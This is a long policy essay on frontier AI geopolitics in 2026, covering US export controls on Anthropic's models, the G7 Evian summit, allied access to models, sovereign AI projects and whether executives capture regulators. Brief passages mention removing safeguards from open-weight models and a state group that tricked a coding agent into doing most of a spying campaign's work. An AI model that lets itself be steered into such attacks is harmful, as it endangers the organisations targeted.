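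The tests may also understate the risk from Kimi K3 relative to American models, because the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards. An ordinary hacker who subscribes to an American model has to get past those safeguards, and may therefore get more help from a weaker model that does not refuse. Callahan (2026), in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback’*, notes that people who run their own copies of the weights also avoid any controls on Moonshot's service.

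The US government could forbid American companies to host Kimi K3, and its chip rules might delay the next version, but neither step would remove the copies on other people's computers. A ban on a closed American model therefore keeps an ability unavailable only until an open model has it too. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that UK AISI found the gap in cyber ability between open and closed models had shrunk during 2026. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with the open models, but the finding is UK AISI's.

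### Stopping, compelling and replacing

The June 12 order stopped a closed model within hours, which is strong evidence that a home state can do so. There is much less evidence that such orders are lawful, since no judge ruled on this one. The statute clearly gives the EU power to restrict a model's sale, but that power is untested on a frontier developer.

The evidence on governments' power to compel AI companies is mixed. Governments can make companies hand over information, as Biden's reporting rule and California's law show, but there is no public case of the US government forcing a frontier company to supply or retrain a model against its will. Most of the pressure in 2026 came from threats to stop companies from doing something. For example, Anthropic promised the Commerce Department earlier access to future models while two of its products were under export control.

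Emil Michael has openly vowed to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, argues that the June controls turned the government's framework for testing frontier models into licensing that is "voluntary" in name only. Some officials had wanted mandatory testing, but David Sacks persuaded the administration to keep it voluntary, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). By October the government had still not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether companies could share them with foreign governments, as Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions*.

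The Pentagon showed that it could replace Anthropic with other companies in about seven months, which is strong evidence that a large customer can switch suppliers. There is no public evidence, however, that any government can train a frontier model with its own staff. The US government could probably afford to try, since the Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes about $30.4 billion for programmes under the Defense Production Act alone. But it would still have to recruit the researchers, obtain the chips and keep up with companies that release new models every few months.

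Grogan argues that a separate, classified line of AI development is already diverging from the commercial one, with different data and abilities that the public cannot see. Secrecy makes this hard to rule out. But the classified systems the Pentagon has described run models from commercial suppliers. Officials would also have had less reason to bargain with Anthropic over Claude and Mythos if they had their own equivalents.

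A government could try to take over a company instead. The Defense Production Act originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. In 1952, President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he lacked the authority. During the seizure, Truman's commerce secretary told the steel companies' presidents to stay on and manage the mills for the government. A government that seized a frontier AI company would also need its researchers to stay on.

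## What governments without a leading AI company can obtain

Most governments could not seize a frontier AI company, because these companies are in other countries. They have to persuade a company to supply them, and its home state can block the supply whatever the company has promised.

### What an executive's promise is worth

A foreign government can get a lot from a chief executive, including early access for its testers and a place on the list of users for a restricted model, but the executive cannot promise that any of this will last. Suppose that in May 2026 Amodei had told Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, that Canadian hospitals could rely on Anthropic's newest models for five years. Even if he had meant it, the June 12 order would have forced him to break that promise within weeks. Canadian law could not have protected the company from prosecution in the United States.

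Ordinary contracts were not much help either. Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, point out that businesses' continuity plans covered supplier failures. In June the supplier was working normally, but the law barred it from serving them, and foreign customers usually had no contractual remedy. Customers who used the models through a big cloud company lost access at the same time, because the order applied to Anthropic itself.

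Foreign governments have some power over American companies that sell in their markets. The European Union, for instance, can fine a developer or restrict its model. This power lets them remove a product from their market, but in June the Europeans wanted to regain access to one.

### How allied leaders reacted

Carney responded by looking for more suppliers. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said that Europe needed to catch up on technology (Rose, 2026, *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs*). Catching up would take years, so it would not help a German company that had just lost access to Fable 5.

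Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, was more conciliatory. At the Evian lunch she praised the United States for making AI companies act responsibly, and said both sides would gain if Europeans used the best models. Stargardter quotes her reason: "We use each other's trusted technology, and our financial systems are interconnected." No European bank had access to Mythos at the time, and a successful attack on a large one could cause losses in New York too. The United States therefore had a selfish reason to share the model, at least with banks.

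Macron criticised the order but thought it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models. His main argument was that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment. He also promised more money for French AI as insurance in case cooperation failed, according to Newsday. The French prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, had just announced another €655 million for AI and the end of a controversial contract with the American software company Palantir (Jucan, 2026, *Franța face o nouă mutare în „războiul AI*).

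Macron's warning has some force because the American companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad. But in June, most alternatives to Anthropic were other American companies or Chinese ones. Buyers can carry out this kind of threat much more easily over a decade than within a few months.

### The trusted-partners scheme for allies

On June 16, the day before the lunch, Reuters reported that G7 leaders were discussing exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the order's ban on foreign nationals. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) cites three diplomatic sources and reports that delegates had raised the idea with the Americans, mainly Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, on the sidelines of the opening dinner. One source said not to expect a statement on the subject the next day.

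The *New York Post* reported the opposite on the same day. Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, had asked for an exemption for British citizens and companies. A Trump administration official told the newspaper that exempting another country would be "completely illogical", because the order was meant to protect American technology. Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026) relayed the story.

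Both reports could be accurate, since the diplomats were describing what their governments wanted and the American official what his government was willing to give. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* treats the scheme as an emerging compromise, arguing that the United States could not entirely shut out its allies. But the United States had done so four days earlier, and the allies could not rule out its doing so again.

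Macron then predicted progress on access within weeks, and in a sense he was right. The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) reported that the trusted partners in Lutnick's letter of June 26 were all American. Four days later, Lutnick withdrew all the controls. The allies regained access to Fable 5 through a bargain between Lutnick and Anthropic, but they received no assurance about access to the next model.

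Access to the more restricted Mythos line came slowly. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got Mythos 5 in September, three months after the first selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). That same month, Anthropic was offering the successor, Mythos 5.1, only to a set of American organisations. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to add partners in other countries "as quickly as possible", so the company was willing to supply them but still waiting for the government.

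The American "trusted partner" programme, which gives companies early access to new models, is separate from the plan discussed at Evian and has also caused a lot of confusion, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*.

Macron tried again in November with the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), whose signatories endorse advanced AI that is "widely available to all". OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed it and promised to build shutdown mechanisms. The French safety group CeSIA thinks the text lacks enforcement power, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). A more basic problem for access is that a company's signature does not bind the Commerce Department.

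As of early December 2026, no trusted-partners scheme for allied countries is publicly known. Governments may have reached private understandings with the United States, but a hospital or bank could hardly plan around an arrangement it didn't know about.

### How concentrated frontier AI is

The allies have few alternatives because the United States and China have most of the computing power and nearly all of the best models. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the two countries control about 90 percent of computing power and that all fifty of the top-ranked models come from them. For both figures they cite an index that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, first published in April 2026.

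The August update, CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, broadly supports both figures but words them more carefully. It describes 90 percent of the computing power as located in the two countries, which is different from being controlled by them. An American company's data centre in Norway counts towards Norway's share, although the US government can still give orders to its owner. American control may therefore be greater than the figure suggests. The figure is also fairly old, since CNAS took it from a June 2025 analysis by the research group Epoch AI. CNAS now attributes "virtually all" of the top-ranked models to American and Chinese companies. One or two European models on the list would make little difference to a government that wants the best.

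Governments have responded with "sovereign AI" projects, publicly funded efforts to build computing power, models or data at home. The CNAS (2026) index lists 16 governments with such projects in 2023 and 67 countries plus the EU by mid-2026, though 40 percent of those countries had only one project. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed investment, which includes both money already spent and plans that have only been announced.

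Woodward and Rogoyski report that about 70 percent of these projects have a foreign partner, usually an American one. That matches the April edition of the index, but by August the share had fallen to 63 percent, and about half of the projects added since January disclosed no foreign partner. A project without a foreign partner can still depend on foreign chips, so the fall doesn't necessarily show progress towards independence. For example, SK Telecom led a group of South Korean companies and universities that trained a large model, A.X K1, from scratch. The index lists only South Korean partners, but the group trained the model on up to 1,536 Nvidia chips. That is at most about 1.5 percent of the 100,000 chips that Woodward and Rogoyski give as the normal size of a frontier cluster in 2026.

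### Woodward and Rogoyski's strategy

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no country outside the United States and China can realistically keep up with frontier AI development. A single training run for a large frontier model will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027 if current cost trends continue. They recommend cheaper protections instead.

Dependent governments should negotiate guarantees like those countries already use for energy and defence supplies. The United States would publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult allies beforehand and exempt them where it could. In return, allies could draw on their own strengths, such as the Dutch company ASML's world lead in machines that print advanced chips.

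The history of satellite navigation shows the limits of such assurances. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Despite decades of alliance with the United States, Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, because, as Woodward and Rogoyski put it, assurances "are never fully credible". A guarantee on AI would have the same weakness, but it would still be worth having, since even a week's notice in June would have let customers move their work to another model. Governments might have to make concessions to get one. The Emirates got their large AI partnership with the United States by accepting American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China.

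**Running models on domestic hardware.** A country that cannot train a frontier model can still run one trained by someone else, a process called inference. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national system for government and critical infrastructure would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A 100,000-chip training cluster costs three to five billion dollars. They also want organisations to have two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, and to practise switching to a model run domestically.

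CNAS objects that building national data centres only shifts a country's dependence from American cloud companies to other American technology, such as chips. That is true, but a country can lose a cloud service much faster than it can lose installed hardware. Anthropic's models became unavailable in an evening, while chips that a government had already installed would keep working after the United States stopped selling new ones. The government would have some time to find an alternative before its chips were badly out of date.

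**Open-weight models as a hedge.** A government also needs a model to run on that hardware, and many countries start from one whose weights are public. consensusdrift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a post by one of the CNAS index's authors, counts 40 national model projects in the April edition that had disclosed how they were building their models. Of these, 19 adapted an open-weight model, 17 started from scratch and four did both. By August, Meta's Llama was the most common starting point, so these countries often depend on American work here too, although nobody can take back the copies they already have.

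Woodward and Rogoyski think open-weight models are a more capable hedge than people usually assume, but also more vulnerable to political decisions. Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model that UK AISI and CAISI tested in July, is good enough for a lot of defensive work, such as sorting security alerts and reviewing code. But its developer recommends running it on at least 64 linked chips, so a government would need the hardware as well as the weights. China could also stop its companies from publishing future models.

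The United States might also restrict the use of Chinese open-weight models as a hedge. In July, after reports that it was considering such limits, companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta published a joint statement defending open models. OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite in Washington that week. A ban might stop American cloud companies from hosting such a model for French customers, so Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the weights themselves. They concede that an older or weaker model gives defenders "a floor, not parity", and that attackers can download the same weights and remove the safeguards.

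**Regional pooling.** Small countries can share supercomputers that none of them could afford alone. Woodward and Rogoyski point to the EU's shared supercomputers and to one in India, financed by the Emirates and using American chips. The partners would have to agree in advance who gets priority in an emergency, when all of them would want to use the machine at once.

**Talent.** Governments need people who can test models and adapt them, and Woodward and Rogoyski think a programme for this would cost tens of millions of dollars a year. They cite Stanford University figures showing that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017. Other countries may therefore find it easier now to keep their own experts.

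**Basic security.** A real attack supports the case for spending on ordinary defences. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had tricked the company's coding agent into doing an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. Only a few of the break-ins succeeded. Woodward and Rogoyski say that AI-run campaigns so far have exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched software and default passwords. They think that for a country with little money, a pound spent on fixing these almost certainly buys more protection today than a pound spent on training a model. This is their most convincing advice, and a country can follow it without another government's approval.

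They acknowledge gaps in their evidence. Much of what they know about AI-run attacks comes from Anthropic's account of how people misused its product. Their cost figures are rough, and they generalise from one export order that the United States largely reversed within weeks. They answer the objection that June was an aberration by arguing that governments tend to reuse tools that have worked. Lutnick's explicit right to reimpose the controls supports this argument.

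They also consider the possibility that AI's hacking abilities will level off, which would make an older model adequate for longer. They think planning on this would be unwise, and the cryptographic discoveries announced in December make a levelling off look even less likely.

### The European and Canadian plans

The European Commission presented its technology sovereignty package in June 2026, shortly before the Evian summit, including proposed laws to strengthen European cloud, AI and chip companies. The best-known funding comes from an earlier programme, InvestAI. Carney proposed a different approach at Davos in January, urging "middle powers" to work together so that they would not have to choose between the great powers and the giant technology companies.

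| | European Union | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Build up European industry and computing power, and depend less on American companies | Cooperate with other democracies on AI while building computing power at home |
| Date | InvestAI in February 2025; sovereignty package in June 2026 | Computing programme in 2024; Davos speech in January 2026 |
| Money | Target of €200 billion, most of it from private investors | C$2 billion for domestic computing, then about C$926 million in the 2025 budget, mostly from funds already set aside |

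The European sum is an investment target, so it is not directly comparable with a Canadian budget line. It would also buy less than its size suggests. InvestAI is meant to start four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each, or at most about 500,000 in total. Colossus 2, a single American site belonging to SpaceX's AI business, already has about 550,000. Europe will have to import the chips, and its industrial electricity costs roughly twice as much as America's.

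Canada's C$2 billion would buy less than half of one frontier cluster, which helps explain why Carney wants partners. Canada also has Cohere, which hopes to sell its models to the other G7 countries. The Canadian approach needs less money than Europe's plan, but it works only if countries competing for the same investment agree to buy from one another. Europe's plan would at least leave it with a lot of hardware for running models, whoever trained them.

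Bitter expects the G7 countries to pursue independence while cooperating with the United States, and says hundreds of billions of dollars are going towards independence. Not all of his examples would replace Claude or ChatGPT. France's PROQCIMA, for instance, is a programme to build quantum computers.

### Britain

Britain has more to bargain with than most dependent countries, because it has UK AISI and Google DeepMind's headquarters. But Woodward and Rogoyski count it among the countries without a frontier laboratory, since DeepMind's parent company is American. DeepMind's presence in London gives Britain jobs and expertise, but not the power to decide who may use Google's models.

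The British government has followed much of the strategy that Woodward and Rogoyski recommend. It has committed £2 billion to increase public computing power twentyfold by 2030, and in April 2026 it launched a £500 million investment fund for British AI companies. A group of British firms is building a national open-weight model on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol. But Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts of power, while a frontier training cluster draws 130 to 180 megawatts.

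In September 2026 Britain found that its testers' access to new models also depended on the United States. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1. A senior US official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners, and that it could ask "because they're American companies".

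It is reasonable for the United States to want to go first, since a model that finds new flaws also threatens American networks. But the delay also disadvantaged the United States, because UK AISI can help most when it sees a model before release, and it had found weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards that the company had missed. The official also said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. However, Anthropic says UK AISI tried to break Fable 5's safeguards before the model's June launch, so any earlier version of the policy must have left UK AISI time to test it.

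On October 11 the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had already reversed the request and that American developers could again share models with UK AISI before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The report gave no reason. Britain's usefulness may have helped, since CAISI had worked with UK AISI on the Kimi K3 tests only three months earlier. Woodward and Rogoyski had written before the dispute that Britain's remaining weakness was "chiefly diplomatic rather than technical", and the dispute fits that view, since a bigger supercomputer in Bristol would not have given British testers access to Mythos 5.1.

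## How much influence the executives' access gives them

When the White House asked AI companies to keep new models from British testers, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. Three months earlier, its chief executive sat next to the president of France. Writers on the subject disagree about which event better shows who has the power.

### Rivals to states, subjects of states, or captors

Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group, has the boldest view. In *The Technopolar Moment* (2021) he argued that people should think of the biggest technology companies as "similar to states", because they exercise "a form of sovereignty" over digital space. In one of his examples, Facebook and Twitter suspended Trump's accounts after the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, though no court or legislature had told them to. Bremmer revised the thesis in *The Technopolar Paradox*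 (2025), arguing that corporate and state power were merging, as technology leaders gained a hold on the US government while China's government kept its hold on companies there.

The idea that states are losing authority is older than AI. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) traces it to Susan Strange, a scholar of international political economy who wrote in the 1990s of "the declining authority of states". Axios applied much the same idea to Evian, describing the executives as "treated as peers" by the leaders and calling Anthropic's dispute with Trump "a small test run" for later conflicts.

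A second view holds that the companies are still subject to their home state. Harvard international relations professor Stephen Walt replied to Bremmer in *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021) that states can still tax, regulate and police these companies, which have no territory or armed forces. Altman took this view when he told the leaders that OpenAI would obey American law. Li (2026) notes in *G7 AI talks reveal trust gap behind US model power* that the companies asked for global rules while American strategic interests were increasingly shaping those rules.

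Events in June supported this view. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that the industry had relied heavily on Trump's hands-off approach and was now reeling, and that some people in it longed for regulation like Biden's. R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) reports that Adam Thierer, a fellow at the libertarian institute, thought the administration's first priority had become "taking down Anthropic".

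The third view is that access leads to regulatory capture, in which regulators serve the industry they oversee instead of the public. Behram observes that the G7 had until recently treated the executives as "subjects of regulation rather than partners in it". Abiri, a law professor, thinks governments have abandoned safety rules "because it serves powerful interests, not because it serves security". Supporters of this view also object that nobody elected Altman or Amodei to help decide public security questions.

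Reis quotes the theorist Kenneth Waltz, who called an agent powerful if he affects others more than they affect him. By that standard, the US government was clearly more powerful than Anthropic in June. A country with no frontier AI company is often less powerful than the companies, because it needs their models more than they need its business. Bremmer's thesis therefore describes Kenya's position better than America's. The capture view is compatible with either balance of power, because an official who can shut a company down may still take most of his ideas from it.

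### How to tell whether a request had any effect

The political scientist Robert Dahl gave the standard definition of power in 1957: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Executives do not meet that definition just by having lunch with government leaders, or just because a government makes a decision that happens to please their company.

A better test of influence is to follow one request through three stages: what the executive asked for and when, whether the request appears in a text that governments adopted, and whether any government acted on it. Success at all three stages does not show influence if the government already wanted the same thing, or if somebody else was pushing harder for it. The researcher therefore also needs to know the government's position before the meeting.

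This test misses some kinds of influence. A company may prevent a proposal from reaching a draft, which leaves no text to compare. It may also spend several years shaping what officials consider reasonable, so that they propose what it wants without being asked. And a request can fail at one meeting and succeed a year later, so a negative result six months after Evian is provisional.

### The Evian requests

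G7 governments had a position before the executives arrived in France. Their digital and technology ministers had adopted a declaration in Paris on May 29 (G7, 2026). The ministers were concerned about cyberattacks and biological threats, according to CADE Project's *G7 ministers back AI openness, synthetic content detection, and child online safety*. They also reaffirmed support for the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 scheme begun under Japan's 2023 presidency, in which developers voluntarily report how they manage risk.

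The leaders included none of the executives' proposals in their text from Evian. They told finance ministers to consult "tech companies", so the companies' only demonstrable gain was more access.

After the summit, governments moved slowly towards something like Altman's forum. Macron had promised a ministerial meeting in September. On September 22, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had talked to his counterparts about setting up an organisation for AI safety, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). The digital ministers met by video on October 20.

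The Japanese news report *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) summarises the statement that France issued as chair of the G7 digital ministers' meeting. The ministers discussed what developers could do to reduce risk at every stage, including before a model goes on the market, and agreed that members needed to coordinate how they share information about incidents. But they preferred existing bodies to a new one, and named the international standards organisations, a working party at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a network of government testers and the Hiroshima reporting scheme. A new high-level group was only an option, and would connect four G7 groups that now deal with AI security separately, under digital, cybersecurity, finance and foreign ministries.

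The participants listed for the session on AI security are the G7 members, the EU and the OECD, with no companies. The statement offers developers and independent experts voluntary cooperation. This is close to what Macron had wanted at Evian, where, according to Newsday, he told reporters that the "relevant agencies must first cooperate", government to government.

Hassabis's proposal for a standards body got further inside the US government, for a while. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that officials circulated a draft order for a self-regulatory organisation of companies that make state-of-the-art models. The draft closely matches what Hassabis wanted, but officials could have had the idea first, since he told the leaders that "everyone's been talking about" such a body.

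| Request | Evian text | Government action | Other possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| International testing forum (Altman) | Absent | G7 digital ministers listed a high-level group as an option in October | France and Canada had already backed an international AI partnership at the OECD |
| US-led standards body (Hassabis) | Absent | Draft US order for a self-regulatory body, which stalled | The idea was already in circulation |
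| Joint limits on chips for China (Amodei, according to unnamed sources) | Absent | The United States tightened its own rules in November | The United States had restricted these chips since 2022 |

None of the three requests passes the test. The November chip rule comes closest to what an executive reportedly asked for, but Amodei wanted joint limits, and the United States acted alone, continuing a four-year-old policy.

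The Paris Call of November 9 shows how hard it is to tell whether executives influenced the leaders or simply agreed with them. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) describes reliable AI as an "unprecedented" driver of progress and calls for advanced AI to be available to all. Altman had told the leaders much the same in June. But wide availability was also what Macron most wanted from Washington, so he did not need Altman to suggest it.

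### The order Trump declined to sign on May 21

A month before Evian, a few technology executives had a much more visible effect on policy without attending a summit. Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on Thursday, May 21, with AI chief executives present, but he called off the signing hours beforehand. According to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks had all spoken to him between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. PYMNTS reports that Musk publicly disputed that he had pressed for the delay.

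The timing suggests that the calls probably mattered, but Trump also had his own objections. A source told Axios that the delay was mainly because he "just hates regulation", and he told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Semafor reports that the industry's push worked because it appealed to officials at the National Economic Council and on the vice president's staff who already favoured faster AI development.

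Sacks is hard to classify as a voice of either government or industry. Axios called him an adviser to Trump, but Fortune (2026) reports that he had stepped down as the White House's AI chief in late March. He was a venture capitalist by profession. The president may have listened to him as a former colleague, an investor, or both.

The industry was also divided. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured the voluntary vetting system, according to Fortune. So two of the three leading frontier companies wanted an order that a competitor's phone call may have helped to stop.

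Trump signed a revised order twelve days later. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that senior aides persuaded him that the administration could not put off having a framework for ever. The main change was to the period in which the government could examine a model before its wider release. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, some people in the industry wanted 14, and the signed order allowed 30. On that one point the objectors got most of what they asked for:

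(90 − 30) ÷ (90 − 14) = 60 ÷ 76 ≈ 79 percent

Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico's judgment that this was "the AI industry's latest victory". But Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance who works at the Washington lobbying firm BGR, thought Sacks might have won the battle over the delay but "lost the war". BGR (2026) found the rest of the order substantially the same. The government still sets the standard for which models the order covers, and Treasury kept a prominent role in finding and fixing security flaws, although one industry source had questioned its expertise.

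Cooksey is closer to the truth than Politico. Participation was voluntary in both versions, so the 60 days were a real but limited gain. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used a different power, which the objectors had left unchanged. They also left unresolved whether a long American review would stop companies from giving a model to allied governments for testing. Axios reported in May that people in the industry were asking about this, and Britain's testers ran into the problem in September.

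The signed order gives companies some say over public security. BGR notes that the government and the developer choose together which trusted partners get a covered model early. A developer can therefore influence which bank or power company gets a head start on its attackers. In April, Anthropic had chosen the first users of Mythos Preview by itself, so the order arguably reduced the company's discretion. Much of what worries critics about unelected executives comes from their ownership of the models and would remain even if they had no access to presidents.

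### Who set the terms in later talks

Governments appear to have set the terms in U.S.-China diplomacy. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. In *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, according to Voice of America, but no written statement from the talks included this.

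These accounts attribute every position to the presidents or their officials and none to an executive. Companies may have briefed the American side beforehand, but the dialogue concerns military command and relations between two nuclear powers, where a government has its own experts and a strong reason to keep outsiders away. The dialogue also includes China, which the Evian meeting left out. Bitter thinks that absence leaves open whether a framework built by the G7 and American companies could ever claim universal legitimacy.

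Britain's proposed Manchester Compact also began with a government. On November 30 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026). The compact is only a proposal, so it is too early to say what part executives will play. Burnham will need their cooperation on disclosure, at least, because they learn of most incidents first.

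The companies had a much larger part in an accord that Trump announced on September 29. He said he and a group of AI company leaders had signed it, and that it provided for internal and external reviews of the technology, according to Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The headline's term "self-police" is accurate if a company can choose its own external reviewer.

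### Limits the companies propose for themselves

On the day of Burnham's appeal, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies across the industry agree on limits to how far a model may exceed human ability. A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

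Such a rule requires a way to measure ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one piece at a time and assigns a probability, p, to each piece that actually comes next. Over N pieces:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives every correct piece of text a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and raising that probability to one in five lowers the perplexity to 5. A lower score means better prediction, and models that predict text better have usually been more capable in other ways too.

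Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that relying on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results.

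Kaplan's objections are convincing. Practice can make a model far better at breaking into a network without making it any better at predicting newspaper articles. A company near the limit could also train its model to answer in one fixed style, which would worsen its predictions of ordinary text but leave its dangerous skills intact. Perplexity also has no natural threshold for human-level ability. Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that even small models of that time beat people at this task. Somebody would have to choose each limit, and Altman and Brockman's plan gives that choice to the companies.

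Kaplan also wrote in his reply that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 computing operations, and that public estimates were usually too high. Lawmakers needed this information, but California's legislators chose the 10^26 threshold in SB 53 without it. The law may still cover some of these models because it also counts later rounds of training.

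The exchange was more open than anything at Evian, because both companies argued in public and one of them published data. But they were still two competitors discussing rules for themselves. Neither proposal would bind a company that declined to join, and the limits would have no legal force unless a government adopted them.

### Does all this amount to capture?

In a paper written before the events of 2026, Abiri uses the name "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. Abiri rejects three assumptions behind this belief: that a lead gained by moving fast will last, that rules slow innovation, and that racing makes a country safer. Against the first, Abiri cites the performance gap between American and Chinese systems, which fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. If rivals catch up that quickly, a country that scrapped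 its safeguards has given up lasting protection for a few months' lead.

Companies have used the race with China as an argument. Abiri quotes OpenAI's 2025 warning to the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Trump gave the same reason for refusing to sign in May.

The weak step in Abiri's argument is inferring that technology companies caused deregulation from the fact that it suits many of them. A president who dislikes regulation on principle would deregulate without their help. The argument also fits 2025 better than 2026, when the same administration put export controls on one frontier company and reviewed the models of others. A government captured by the industry would not normally treat the industry's leaders this way, although it might do so to one company on behalf of the rest.

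The companies may also support some regulation out of self-interest. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. A testing body that gets most of its money from the largest developers, as Hassabis proposed, could easily write tests that only large developers can afford to pass. His thresholds and the open-source developers on his proposed board would reduce this risk, but much would depend on who appointed the board.

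Capture can also happen earlier, through control of the agenda. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei et al., 2024) draws on interviews with 17 experts on AI policy. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the interviews as a way the industry gains influence, and "cultural capture through status", in which officials defer to people they admire, came up in seven. The guests of honour at Evian were well placed to gain influence in both ways. 春夏冬 points out that the G7 ministers in October discussed how to manage frontier models across borders and did not discuss stopping their development, which Japan's Communist Party had urged. But governments have their own reasons to avoid that question. Macron told reporters at Evian, "we all want computing capabilities and data centres".

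Reis argues that states often have an incentive to rely on powerful companies rather than constrain them, because those companies add to national power. This explanation does not require officials to be fooled or bought, and it fits the American record fairly well. The US government wanted Anthropic's technology throughout 2026 and punished the company mostly for obstructing the government's plans, which is neither capture nor regulation in the public interest.

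The usual reply to the capture argument is that leaders don't know enough to decide alone. In *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who was then running another AI company, argued that technology companies need to be included in the discussions because they control what governments want to govern. That is a good reason to question executives closely, but a poorer reason to let them propose the rules in the same meeting, especially when governments have their own testers to consult.

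### Minutes, scientists and disclosure

Little of what the executives asked for at Evian is public, and publishing minutes would be the simplest remedy. During the coronavirus pandemic, Britain began publishing the minutes of SAGE, the scientific committee that advises ministers in emergencies. The American law on federal advisory committees does not apply to a G7 lunch, but it generally requires those committees to keep minutes and open their meetings to the public, with exceptions for secret matters.

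If a host published full minutes, leaders might say less to one another, and officials would have to remove the passages about security flaws, which may be the ones that matter most. The host could instead publish each company's requests in writing and keep the discussion private, which would be enough to trace a request to a later decision. Executives should be willing to let voters read what they ask of eight governments.

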